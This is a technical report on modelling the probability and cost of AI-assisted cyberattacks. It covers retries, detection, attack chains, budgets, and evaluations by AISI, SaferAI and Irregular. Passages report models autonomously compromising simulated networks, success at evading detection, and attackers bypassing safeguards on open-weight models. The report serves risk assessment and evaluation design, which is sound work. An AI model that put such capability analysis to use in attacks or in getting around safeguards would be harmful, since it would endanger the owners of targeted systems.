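Suppose attackers start 20 campaigns a year against similar servers. In each campaign they make up to 100 independent attempts, each with success probability p = 0.01, and stop at the first success. A campaign then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.634, so about 12.7 campaigns a year succeed on average.

The analyst can get the same answer by counting attempts. A campaign that stops at its first success makes (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p attempts on average, which is 63.4 here, because some campaigns succeed early. The 20 campaigns therefore make about 1,268 attempts a year, and 1,268 × 0.01 is again 12.7. Mixing the units gives very different results:

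| | Probability per attempt, 0.01 | Probability per campaign, 0.634 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 campaigns a year | 0.2 successes (omits retries) | 12.7 successes (correct) |
| 1,268 attempts a year | 12.7 successes (correct) | 804 successes (counts retries twice) |

The two mistakes cause 63-fold errors in opposite directions. An analyst could easily make the first by taking the number of intrusions from police records and the probability from a benchmark. The second is likely when the analyst takes the number of attempts from network logs and the probability from experts who were thinking of a whole operation.

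If attackers continued after a success and all 20 campaigns used all 100 attempts, they would produce 20 successes on average, and about 12.7 campaigns would have at least one. The analyst should use 20 if every success does new damage, such as giving access to another bank account, and 12.7 if later successes in a campaign add nothing, as with a second working exploit for the same server.

### Where retries belong in a chain of steps

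Under an AND gate, the analyst also has to decide whether attackers can retry a failed step or must restart the whole chain. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with p = 0.1. One pass through all three succeeds with probability 0.001, so the chance of at least one success in 20 passes is 1 − 0.999^20, or 0.020. If the attacker can instead try each step up to 20 times before moving on, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or 0.878, and all three succeed with probability 0.68.

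The 34-fold difference arises because an attacker who retries step by step does not have to repeat steps that have already succeeded. Both approaches take a similar number of tries. Most passes through the whole chain fail at the first step, so 20 passes involve only about 22 tries at individual steps on average, while retrying step by step takes about 23.

A fault tree does not show whether attackers keep their progress when a step fails. Entering a campaign probability in each box under an AND gate implies that they can keep the steps they have completed. Entering per-attempt probabilities and applying the pass@k formula to the result implies that every failure sends them back to the beginning. An analyst who chooses between the two definitions for convenience may change the answer from 2% to 68% without noticing.

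Whether progress lasts depends on what each step produces. An exploit is a file, so the attacker still has it after a later step fails. A stolen password works until someone changes it. Access to a machine may disappear when its owner restarts or cleans it, unless the attacker has installed something that survives. An attacker who impersonates a manager on the phone keeps little if the employee becomes suspicious halfway through the call.

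Many attacks fall between the extremes. Suppose the attacker can keep the result of the first step but must complete the other two together in a single attempt. With up to 20 tries at the first step and 20 at the remaining pair, the chance of success is 0.878 × (1 − 0.99^20), or 0.16. The analyst could draw this as two boxes under an AND gate, one for the first step and one for the pair.

The limit on retries also needs a definition, because 20 tries at each step allows more attempts than 20 tries in total. If all progress is saved but the attacker has only 20 tries to share among the three steps, the attacker needs at least three successes in 20 tries, which has a probability of 0.32.

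### Campaigns that end on detection

So far, failed attempts have cost the attacker nothing but time. Against a live system, a failure may alert the defenders. Suppose each failure ends the campaign with probability h, and otherwise the attacker tries again. An attempt then succeeds with probability p, ends the campaign with probability (1 − p)h, or leads to another attempt. If the attacker never gives up voluntarily, the chance of eventual success is

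p/(p + (1 − p)h).

For p = 0.01 and h = 0.05, the chance that a campaign succeeds is 17% with no cap on attempts and 16% with a cap of 50. A larger budget adds little because the average campaign lasts about 17 attempts.

| Success per attempt, p | h = 0.01 | h = 0.05 | h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.1% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 17% | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 69% | 36% |

The formula takes a simple form on the logit scale. The odds of campaign success are the odds of success in one attempt divided by h, so the logit becomes

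a(θ − b) + ln(1/h).

With detection, retries therefore shift the logistic curve by the same amount at every ability, which is 3.0 logits when h = 0.05. Doubling h halves the attacker's odds of success. The algebra is original, and it has the same form as the result for an imperfect verifier, because a false alarm also ends the campaign without a success.

Detection also makes saved progress more valuable. In the three-step attack with p = 0.1 and h = 0.05, an attacker with unlimited retries at each step succeeds 33% of the time. An attacker who must return to the first step after every failure succeeds only 2% of the time, because repeating steps creates more chances of detection.

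The value of h can differ greatly between steps. It is close to zero while attackers practise on a private copy of the software, and may be high once they are inside a monitored network. Detection can also be unlikely on any one attempt but likely over a whole campaign, which is one reason not to ask experts simply for "the probability of detection". If a detected attacker just moves on to another company, the analyst has to count the new effort as another campaign in the campaign frequency.

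### Attackers who learn and targets that harden

Assuming that a campaign consists of independent attempts with a fixed p is a convenient starting point, but p can change between attempts because attackers learn from failure and defenders repair weaknesses. The formula for several submissions within one attempt also applies to these campaigns, since it lets the chance of success change with each try.

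Suppose p starts at 0.01 and the attacker makes up to 50 attempts. If p stays constant, the chance of at least one success is 39%. If the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise p by 5% of its current value, the chance is 88%. If the target hardens so that p falls by 5% of its current value each time, the chance is 17%, and even unlimited attempts would raise it to only about 18%. Both changes in p are too small to see in a short test, because p would change by at most a fifth of a percentage point over the first four attempts.

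Some hardening happens all at once, as when a software patch completely closes a weakness. The effect then resembles detection, with h as the chance that the owner installs the patch between two attempts. Patches can also help attackers who haven't yet found the weakness. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites British agencies' findings that criminals often work out an exploit from the patch itself, that exploits usually circulate within a week, and that about 10% of devices may remain unpatched after four months. The probability that a campaign succeeds could therefore rise just after a patch appears and then fall as owners install it.

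Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models describe a fixed attack against a fixed defence, although attackers and defenders may react to each other for hours, days or weeks. Analysts could add separate probabilities for each period or a rule for how defenders respond. Either would require more estimates, and participants in the workshop on which the paper draws were already worried about resources for this kind of modelling. Frequently updating a simpler model may be more realistic.

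Records of past campaigns can mislead an analyst who wants to measure learning or hardening. If attackers succeed less often on later attempts, targets may have hardened, or the easy targets may have dropped out after early successes. In the second case, the success probability p may not have changed for any single target. Data that follow individual targets over time are better evidence than a success rate averaged over all targets.

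### One uncertain ability behind several steps

Uncertainty about p affects retries and AND gates in opposite ways. Suppose an analyst thinks a model is equally likely to be weak at a task (p = 0.0001) or competent (p = 0.02). In a campaign of 100 attempts, the weak model would have a 0.01 chance of success and the competent one 0.87, so the correct estimate is their average, 0.44. Putting the mean p of 0.01005 into the pass@k formula gives 0.64, which is too high.

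Suppose the attack has two steps of this kind, and the model is either weak at both or competent at both. Given the model's ability, the steps are independent. The chance of passing both is half of 0.01² plus half of 0.87², or 0.38. Treating the two campaigns as independent would give 0.44², or 0.19, about half as much.

The errors are opposite because shared ability makes successes cluster. Retrying requires only one success. A competent model averages two in 100 attempts, and any after the first add nothing, while the weak model usually gets none. At least one success is therefore less likely than the mean p implies. An AND gate requires success at every step, and clustering makes that more likely because a model that has passed one step is probably the competent one.

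The two errors can partly cancel, which makes them harder to notice. The table compares the correct result with two shortcuts:

| Steps that must all succeed | Correct | Mean p at every step | Correct campaign probability for each step, then multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Using the mean p everywhere happens to give nearly the right answer with two steps, but it overstates the risk with one step and understates it with three. In the two-step case, correcting only the treatment of retries would make the estimate much worse.

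Assuming independence overstates the risk at an OR gate, as it does with retries. If the attacker can take either of two routes and both depend on the same model, at least one succeeds with probability 0.50, whereas assuming independence would give 0.68. A backup route adds little to the attacker's chance of success if the model that failed on the first route is also likely to fail on the second.

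The analyst can avoid all these errors by calculating in the following order:

1. Fix the model's ability at one possible value.
2. Calculate the campaign probability for each step at that ability, including retries, detection and the limits on effort.
3. Combine the steps through the AND and OR gates.
4. Repeat for the other possible abilities and average the results, weighting each by its probability.

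In a computer simulation, this means drawing one value for the model's ability in each run and using it for every step that depends on the model. Drawing a separate probability for each box would wrongly treat the steps as independent again. The same method works for other shared unknowns, such as whether the defenders have good monitoring.

If the analyst is unsure about the difficulty of each step for unrelated reasons, they can vary those uncertainties separately instead of including them in the shared part. In the two-step example, the joint probability would be 0.19 if all the uncertainty were separate and 0.38 if all of it were shared. A realistic mixture would fall in between.

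Multiplying conditional probabilities is another correct way to handle an AND gate. If the first campaign succeeded, the model is almost certainly the competent one, so the second succeeds with probability 0.86, and 0.44 × 0.86 is again 0.38. This works if the expert estimating the second probability treats the first success as evidence about the model. A success rate from a separate test of the second step doesn't include that evidence, so using it as the conditional probability would give 0.19.

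Jackson and colleagues write that analysts often assume parameters are independent but can rarely justify it, and note that a model good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection. Five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45, and they warn that estimating the relationship in every pair could add more uncertainty than it removes. Using one shared ability is simpler, because a single distribution for θ replaces the 45 relationships. However, it assumes that the same kind of ability matters at every step, which may be a poor approximation if an attack combines, for example, exploit writing with persuasion.

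Uncertain ability also affects the use of incident records. In the example with 100 attempts, campaigns with the weak model last almost 100 attempts on average, and those with the competent model last about 43. Records of many such campaigns would average 0.44 successes and 71 attempts per campaign, or about 0.6% per attempt, although the mean p is 1%. Multiplying the recorded number of attempts by the mean p from a test would give 0.72 successes per campaign instead of 0.44. Matching the units is therefore not always enough when p varies.

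### How published cyber risk models count attempts

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, has published the most detailed models of this kind. Murray and colleagues set out its general method, which multiplies the number of actors, the yearly attempts per actor, the probability of success and the damage from a successful attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios, from simple phishing to state espionage.

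An earlier SaferAI pilot shows that expert estimates can leave the number of attempts unclear. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create and deploy malware with a model's help. They gave the experts a baseline of 25% without AI and showed them the hardest benchmark task the model could solve. The experts asked how long the group had, whether the model could solve the task once or consistently, and whether it needed one attempt or several. They made slightly different assumptions when they answered.

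If the 25% meant success in one independent attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 94% of the time. If it meant success in a campaign, it would already account for retries. The experts' average estimates for a model that could solve the hardest tasks ranged from about 40% to 65%, mostly because they disagreed about how well such tasks represent real malware work. The wording probably added to the spread, but the study cannot separate the two causes.

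The later models have a more detailed structure. SaferAI chose broad steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that groups attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving between machines. It had considered building a narrower attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes through one typical network, but rejected the idea because data on specific networks are sparse and experts would have to supply too many estimates.

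The ransomware scenario for small and medium-sized companies includes full baseline figures for when AI gives attackers little help. Each actor is a criminal group of about ten people. The most likely values are ten groups and 200 attempts per group per year. An attempt begins when a group launches an exploit against a vulnerable device, and it succeeds if the group completes every step up to and including stealing and encrypting the data. Nine steps have probabilities below 100%, ranging from 50% for running malicious code to 90% for collecting data, and the product of the nine is 6.4%.

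These values imply about 13 technically successful attacks per group per year, or 128 in total. A successful attack costs its victim an expected $165,000 in ransom, which allows for the 70% who do not pay, and about $650,000 in recovery costs. The product is around $104 million a year. (This multiplies the most likely values as a simple illustration. SaferAI draws each value from a distribution, so its averages differ.)

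SaferAI's model assumes that half of all attempts fail after about a day, a quarter fail after five days, and the rest take ten days and may succeed. A ten-day attempt is closer to a campaign in the sense used here, though SaferAI uses "campaign" for activity aimed at hundreds or thousands of targets, such as mass phishing.

The ransomware model accounts for retries in more than one place. A second exploit launched against the same device would add to the count of 200 attempts. But for running malicious code, SaferAI allows for an attacker trying another technique after the first one fails, so the 50% probability already includes those retries.

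Suppose AI lets a group try up to five independent exploits on each of 200 devices, and each exploit has a 60% chance of gaining initial access, as in the baseline. The chance of access per device rises to 99%, and the number of successful attacks rises from 13 to 21 a year. An analyst who also multiplied the number of attempts by five would count the extra exploits twice and get 105 successful attacks a year.

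The ransomware model places writing or obtaining the exploit in an earlier step, which it treats as certain to succeed. It accounts for groups that cannot prepare an attack by lowering the number of attempts per year. Better exploit writing would therefore affect the number of attempts or the chance of initial access, as the model has no separate parameter where an analyst could enter a 1% or 63% chance of producing an exploit. This is reasonable for criminals who can buy exploits, but it would not suit an attacker who needs a new one for a particular server.

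When several techniques could achieve the same step, the SaferAI models use an OR gate if the attacker can try all of them in one attack and a CHOICE gate if the attacker can try only one. If two independent techniques each work half the time, the step succeeds 75% of the time under OR and 50% under CHOICE. The models have no separate gate for retrying the same technique.

Experts also give one probability for all uses of a tactic within an attack. This combines retries, where one success is enough, with repeated uses that must all succeed. If an attacker has to move between machines five times and each move works 90% of the time, all five succeed 59% of the time. Allowing one independent retry per move raises this to 95%. SaferAI acknowledges that experts find it hard to combine repeated uses in their heads, and that later moves may be easier because the attacker can reuse a method that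 already worked.

Counting attempts was difficult even for the baseline. SaferAI obtained three estimates of the number of attempts each group makes per year: 150 based on the work involved, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the income a group would need. The estimate from past successes assumed that about one attempt in ten works, so it depends on the same definition of an attempt as the probability does. SaferAI's appendix also cites a figure of 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022. Multiplying that by 6.4% would give 32 million successful attacks, compared with roughly 2,500 reported attacks in the first quarter of 2025. SaferAI suspected that such counts include every phishing email or scan, and did not use the figure.

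The SaferAI models partly account for shared ability. They estimate each step's probability at a given benchmark score, so a better score can raise the probabilities of several steps together. Each simulation run also uses estimates from a single expert. But the score is set by the hardest task the AI completed in a single-sample test, so experts have to allow for retries themselves. The score also leaves some uncertainty about how well the AI would perform in a real attack. If that uncertainty affects every step, multiplying separately drawn probabilities will tend to understate the chance that all the steps succeed, unless the experts' conditional estimates already account for it.

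*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) presents a successor model. It calculates expected harm by multiplying the number of independent attack attempts or opportunities per year by the probability of success and the harm per success. For ransomware groups, the probability of each step comes from SaferAI's estimates. In the model, AI can increase both the number of attacks and, for the three lower tiers of attackers, the probability of success. An analyst using it would need to make sure that the effect of easy retries is counted in only one of these two factors.

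The models compare as follows:

| | Malware pilot | Ransomware model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A cybercrime group | A group of about ten criminals | One of five tiers, from low-skilled to state-level |
| Attempt | One try at the whole attack | An exploit launched at one device and the steps that follow | An independent attack attempt or opportunity |
| Step probabilities | Three, each given success so far | Nine below 100%, each given the previous success | One for each phase, given success so far |
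| Damage | Economic loss per successful attack | Expected ransom plus recovery costs | Loss per successful attack, unchanged by AI |
| Retries | Depend on each expert's reading | Partly in the number of attempts, partly within steps | In the number of attacks or the length of a test run |

Anterola and colleagues also use success rates from "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated 32-step attack. With 100 million tokens per run, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six of ten. Because these rates cover the whole attack, they already include the effect of shared ability across steps within a run, which multiplying the success rates of separately tested steps might miss. But they are per-attempt rates. If an attacker could make three independent runs, the chance of at least one success would rise from 20% to 49% with GPT-5.5 and from 60% to 94% with Mythos Preview.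 Every model also starts the simulation with the same access, so the analyst must account separately for the difficulty of gaining that access.

The paper's lowest proposed safety threshold would apply when a model's rate of full completion is distinguishable from zero. Under the paper's statistical rule, one success in any number of runs is enough. The threshold therefore refers to a per-attempt rate but depends on the results of the whole campaign, so more runs make it easier to trigger. A model with a 5% chance of full completion per run would cross it 40% of the time in a ten-run test and 92% of the time in a 50-run test. Anterola and colleagues therefore require evaluators to fix the number of runs, the token budget and the test setup in advance.

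## How much effort the probability should assume

To estimate the probability that a campaign succeeds, an analyst has to assume how many attempts the attacker makes and how well they draw out the model's abilities. In the exploit example, going from 10 attempts to 1,000 raises the chance of success from about 10% to almost 100%, so this assumption can matter more than an error in the measured success rate. The analyst can take the level of effort from the evaluator's own test, the budget of a named class of attacker, or a distribution of budgets across all likely attackers.

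### Whose budget to use

Basing the probability on the evaluator's own budget requires no guesses about attackers, but evaluators often choose that budget for unrelated reasons. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI says it caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that the cap understates what the leading models can do. Six of these tasks would take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the cap. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap, so a capped success rate on that task reflects the cap more than the model's ability.

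The assumed effort can be based on what a specific class of actor who might cause the harm could spend. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, the security company Irregular considers attackers with limited resources who target many systems, and judges that they could afford to spend $100 or even $1,000 on an operation. If each run of the exploit task costs $1, that range covers 100 to 1,000 attempts, and the chance of at least one success rises from 63% to nearly 100%. Irregular's range is not based on data about what attackers spend.

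Budgets also vary within any class, and the analyst may not know which class will attack. The third option is to average campaign success over budgets:

P = w₁P_k₁ + w₂P_k₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of campaigns that can afford k₁ attempts, and P_k₁ is the chance of at least one success in k₁ attempts. Suppose 60% of campaigns have $10 to spend, 30% have $100 and 10% have $1,000, and each run still costs $1. The table shows the result for the exploit task and for a task ten times harder.

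| Budget | Share of campaigns | Success if p = 0.01 | Success if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 60% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| $100 | 30% | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| $1,000 | 10% | ≈100% | 63.2% |
| Average over campaigns | | 34.8% | 9.8% |

The average budget is $136, which would give a 75% chance of success on the exploit task, more than twice the correct average probability. The figure is too high because spending beyond the first few hundred dollars raises the average budget but adds almost nothing to the chance of success on that task. The best-funded tenth of campaigns accounts for 29% of successes on the exploit task and 65% on the harder one. Estimates for harder tasks therefore depend more on a few well-funded attackers, about whom the analyst probably knows least.

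If the tree multiplies the result by the number of campaigns per year, the weights must be shares of campaigns, not of actors. A group that runs 50 campaigns a year then counts 50 times as much as a group that runs one.

Richer attackers may also have better tools, so each budget group may need its own θ. Suppose a better scaffold costs $500 to build and triples a small p. An attacker with $600 would have $100 left for runs, which would be worth as much as $300 of runs on the plain scaffold, so they would do better to spend the whole $600 on plain-scaffold runs. The attacker breaks even with a total budget of $750. In general, a scaffold that multiplies p by m pays off once the budget exceeds m/(m − 1) times the scaffold's cost. An attacker who reuses the scaffold against many targets can spread that cost, so it pays off at a much smaller budget per target.

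### Expected cost per success

Irregular proposes measuring expected cost per success, which doesn't require choosing a budget. It is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. If a run costs c dollars on average and succeeds with probability p, this is c/p, the average amount a persistent attacker would spend to succeed once. Irregular gives two examples from its tests of a leading model. In one, the model had to exploit the incorrect use of an encryption scheme, and in the other, it had to move between machines on a network and exploit a publicly known flaw.

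| | Encryption challenge | Network challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.7% | 4.16% |
| Average cost per run | $3.81 | $40.18 |
| Average cost of a successful run | $2.87 | $7.15 |
| Expected cost per success | $224 | $965 |
| Chance of success with $100 | 36% | 8% |
| Chance of success with $1,000 | 99% | 64% |

The last two rows are original calculations that assume independent runs at the observed rates. The challenge with the lower success rate is cheaper to solve, which success rates alone would not show. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when a slim chance of success still means a manageable cost.

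Expected cost can be converted back into a campaign probability. If an attacker has M dollars and the expected cost per success is E, the expected number of successes is M/E, and for small p

P ≈ 1 − e^(−M/E).

Spending the expected cost therefore gives a 63% chance of success, and a 95% chance takes three times as much. An analyst with a distribution over M can average this formula over it, as before.

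The two dollar figures may be quite imprecise. A success rate of 4.16% is about one success in 24 runs. If the sample was 24 runs, the 95% interval for p would run from about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be from $190 to $38,000.

An average cost also hides differences between tasks. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at each of two tasks, each attempt costs $1, and the model succeeds 100 times on one task and once on the other. The pooled cost is about $20 per success, but a success costs $10 on the easy task and about $1,000 on the hard one. An attacker who can choose targets would pay close to $10 per success, but the average would be useless to someone who needs the hard target. If p can be very close to zero, the expected cost for a randomly chosen target can even be infinite, for the same reason that Meir and colleagues found an infinite average number of attempts.

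Irregular says the measure suits attackers who can retry freely and need to succeed only occasionally. It is much less suitable for a skilled group attacking one live system, where a failure might alert the defenders, cause legal or political trouble, or close that route for good. For such a group, a high chance of success within a few attempts matters more than a low price. Test environments also leave out the cost of getting past active defences.

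Irregular treats a task the model never solved as a probable limit of its capability. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on how much testing was done, and Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent, since $10,000 of failed runs is much stronger evidence than $2. After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success per run is about 3/n, so the expected cost per success is probably at least a third of the total spent. By this report's own calculation, that lower bound is about $3,300 after $10,000 of failed runs and 67 cents after $2.

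Irregular sells evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in arguing for more extensive testing. The arithmetic holds regardless, but the company's claim about what attackers can afford needs independent evidence.

### Why cost per success falls and then rises

The expected cost of a success depends on how long each run may continue. In their joint work on difficult cyber challenges, AISI and Irregular found that cost per success fell and then rose as they raised the budget per run. Very short runs rarely succeed, so nearly all the money goes on failures, while very long ones waste money on attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it cannot solve.

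The bottom of the curve lies where another dollar on the current run is exactly as likely to bring success as an average dollar spent on fresh runs. Beyond that point, an attacker who can start again at no extra cost should abandon the run. (This rule is an original derivation. It follows from setting the derivative of cost per success to zero.)

The token budget with the highest success rate per run may not use the fewest tokens per success. In AISI's example of 5% success with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, the short runs would need up to 40 million tokens per success on average, and the long ones up to 167 million. An attacker working on a private copy of the software would prefer the short runs, while one who expected to be detected after a few failures would choose the long ones.

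In Irregular's network challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, while the average run cost $40.18. If every success cost exactly $7.15 and the attacker stopped each run at that point, the expected cost would fall from $965 to $172. Actual successes vary in length, so the real saving would be smaller.

AISI and Irregular suggest calculating the cost at several budgets and taking the lowest, so that evaluators don't overestimate what an attacker would pay. With few successes, however, the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. Evaluators can reduce this bias by choosing the budget on one set of runs and measuring its cost on another.

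### What falling prices change

When prices fall, a fixed sum buys more attempts. If it buys ten times as many, the low end of the campaign curve moves by ln 10, or 2.3 logits, without any change in the model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. Anyone using that model in the same way could then buy five times as many attempts per dollar, a shift of 1.6 logits. A campaign that could afford ten attempts at p = 0.01 before the cut could afford 50 after it, raising its chance of success from 9.6% to 39%.

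Other estimates of price decline are much larger, but they measure a different quantity, the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises work at Epoch AI, a research group, showing that this cost has fallen by a factor of 13 per year. Treating that as 13 times as many attempts would give a shift of 2.6 logits a year.

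However, the cheapest way to reach a given score usually involves a different model. OpenAI's o3 reached 75% on GPQA-Diamond for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. Two models with the same average score can have quite different success rates on one exploit task, and large numbers of attempts magnify the difference. An analyst who raises θ to reflect the newer model and then multiplies k by 13 would count part of the same progress twice.

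The rate of decline varies by task as well. Roodman and Bye estimate a factor of 7 to 10 a year for games and puzzles and 16 to 19 for mathematics. None of their five benchmarks includes cyberattacks. The decline also slows over time, from a factor of 75 a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7 two years later.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) separates the two effects using posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of an unchanged model fell by only 0.10 log points a year, about 10%, while quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Each log point that the price falls adds one unit to ln k, so an unchanged model gains 0.10 logits a year from cheaper attempts. The quality-adjusted estimate is fragile, since leaving out benchmarks that may have leaked into training data moves it by 0.49 log points a year.

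Zhu also found that the price per completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models used more tokens. Lower token use can also offset a higher token price. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the model's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used a third as many on coding tasks, so the work cost about the same. An analyst looking only at token prices would have forecast 60% fewer attempts per dollar.

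Cost per correct answer is the closest measure of what an attacker pays, but its trends also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that this cost fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH-500 but only 3.23 a year on AIME 2024, though both are mathematics tests. It is safer to record how many tokens an attempt uses, recalculate k when that model's price changes, and measure p again when a new model arrives.

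### When one attempt is nearly enough

The number of attempts matters much less once a model succeeds almost every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

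| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

Twelve successes in 12 runs put the 95% lower bound on p at 78%. Even at that bound, a second independent attempt would raise the chance of success to 95%, and a third would add little. The expected cost per success is then close to the cost of one run.

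Extra money mainly lets attackers go after more targets. At the median costs, $1,000 would pay for about two attacks with GPT-6 Astra and nearly six with GPT-6.2 Astra. In a fault tree or event tree, the lower price should therefore mostly raise the number of campaigns per year, because the probability that each one succeeds can hardly rise further. The distribution over budgets also becomes simpler, since it mainly has to capture the share of attackers who can afford a single run.

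The test favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Against a defended company, p could be far lower, and then the choice of k would matter again.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that evading detection remains difficult for the model. It succeeded in 100% of runs on average in both network attacks and vulnerability research, but in only 52% on evading detection, almost unchanged from GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. It did not succeed against fully hardened targets. On a monitored network, a failed evasion may end the campaign, so repeated attempts may help less than they would if each were independent, in which case three attempts at a 52% task would raise the chance of success to 89%.

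### What developers say about effort

Developers' safety thresholds can leave the amount of effort unspecified. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The threshold's wording includes no number of attempts, budget or minimum success rate.

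The threshold then depends heavily on what "can" means. A model that produces such an exploit once in 10,000 runs arguably qualifies, as does one that produces it every time. Requiring exploits in many systems excludes a single fluke, but an attacker with enough money could still meet that requirement by retrying. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. The amount of testing needed to rule it out depends on the effort assumed for the attacker. By November, according to Constantin, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and AISI considered the Zero Energy results consistent with that level for both models.

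Success rates are usually reported with little or no cost analysis. Irregular names two exceptions, both from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and both older than the current models. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the average cost of all trials and of successful trials on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and an update to the GPT-5.2 card gave the cost per success on Irregular's own challenges. AISI says that some organisations report their limits on tokens, turns, time and spending, but not yet consistently.

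OpenAI's refusal figures are more direct evidence about k. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each accepted request allowed one attempt and refusals were independent, the newer model would allow about a fifth as many attempts for the same number of requests, a shift of −1.6 logits and enough to cancel an 80% price cut. The real effect could be larger, because a long attack needs many accepted requests and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It could also be much smaller for an attacker who finds one wording that always works.

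These limits apply only while the developer hosts the model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that models with downloadable weights trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The downloadable models are much cheaper to run, and users can easily bypass their safeguards. An analyst estimating risk over a year should therefore not assume that refusals and account bans will keep k low throughout.

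Setting an elicitation margin is no easier. Irregular recommends a buffer for attackers with better agents or techniques but does not suggest a size. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for its provider, according to EconoTimes (2026). The difference between these averages is 6.4 logits, compared with the 1.2 logits often cited for scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. This result does not justify adding 6.4 logits to an exploit task, but it shows that a margin taken from one benchmark can be far too small for another. A safety test with the standard software would also have assumed less elicitation than went into the higher score, which OpenAI's announcement highlighted.

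### Too much effort or too little

With unlimited independent attempts, any task with p above zero has a campaign probability of 1. Assuming maximal effort can therefore hide differences between models, although the assumption is appealing when the harm would be severe. Suppose a model succeeds once in 100,000 runs at $10 each, so a success costs $1 million on average. An attacker with $10 million would almost certainly succeed, while a criminal with $1,000 would have a 0.1% chance. A threshold based on the first attacker's budget would put this model in the same category as one that succeeds on every run, and developers could no longer use the threshold to decide which model needs stronger safeguards. Unlimited elicitation creates a similar problem, since fine-tuning on enough worked solutions may teach the model the skill the test is meant to detect.

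Assuming too little effort can be just as misleading. AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A test of 100 such runs costs roughly $1,000, and if the chance of success per run, p, is 0.001, the test has a 90% chance of showing no successes. The evaluator would then report a success rate of zero, even though an attacker with $100,000 could afford 10,000 runs and would almost certainly succeed at least once.

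Testing at the attacker's own budget is not enough to show that a campaign would probably fail. To conclude that its chance of success is at most 10%, evaluators need about 28 straight failures for each attempt in the campaign. If evaluators and attackers pay the same price per attempt, that test costs about $28,000 per task for an attacker with $1,000, and $2.8 million per task for one with $100,000. For well-funded attackers, evaluators will usually have to extrapolate from easier tasks or shorter runs, which adds uncertainty.

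The effort to assume therefore depends on the decision. For a yearly estimate of losses from crime, the distribution over budgets is the natural choice, because the total includes every campaign and most campaigns use less than the maximum effort. For a decision to release a model's weights, which a developer cannot take back, the analyst should give more weight to the best-funded attackers and to the lower prices of later years. A safety threshold needs a stated budget, as in "at most a 10% chance for an attacker with $10,000". Developers should fix that budget before they see the results, because otherwise they could make a borderline model pass by lowering the budget instead of changing the model.
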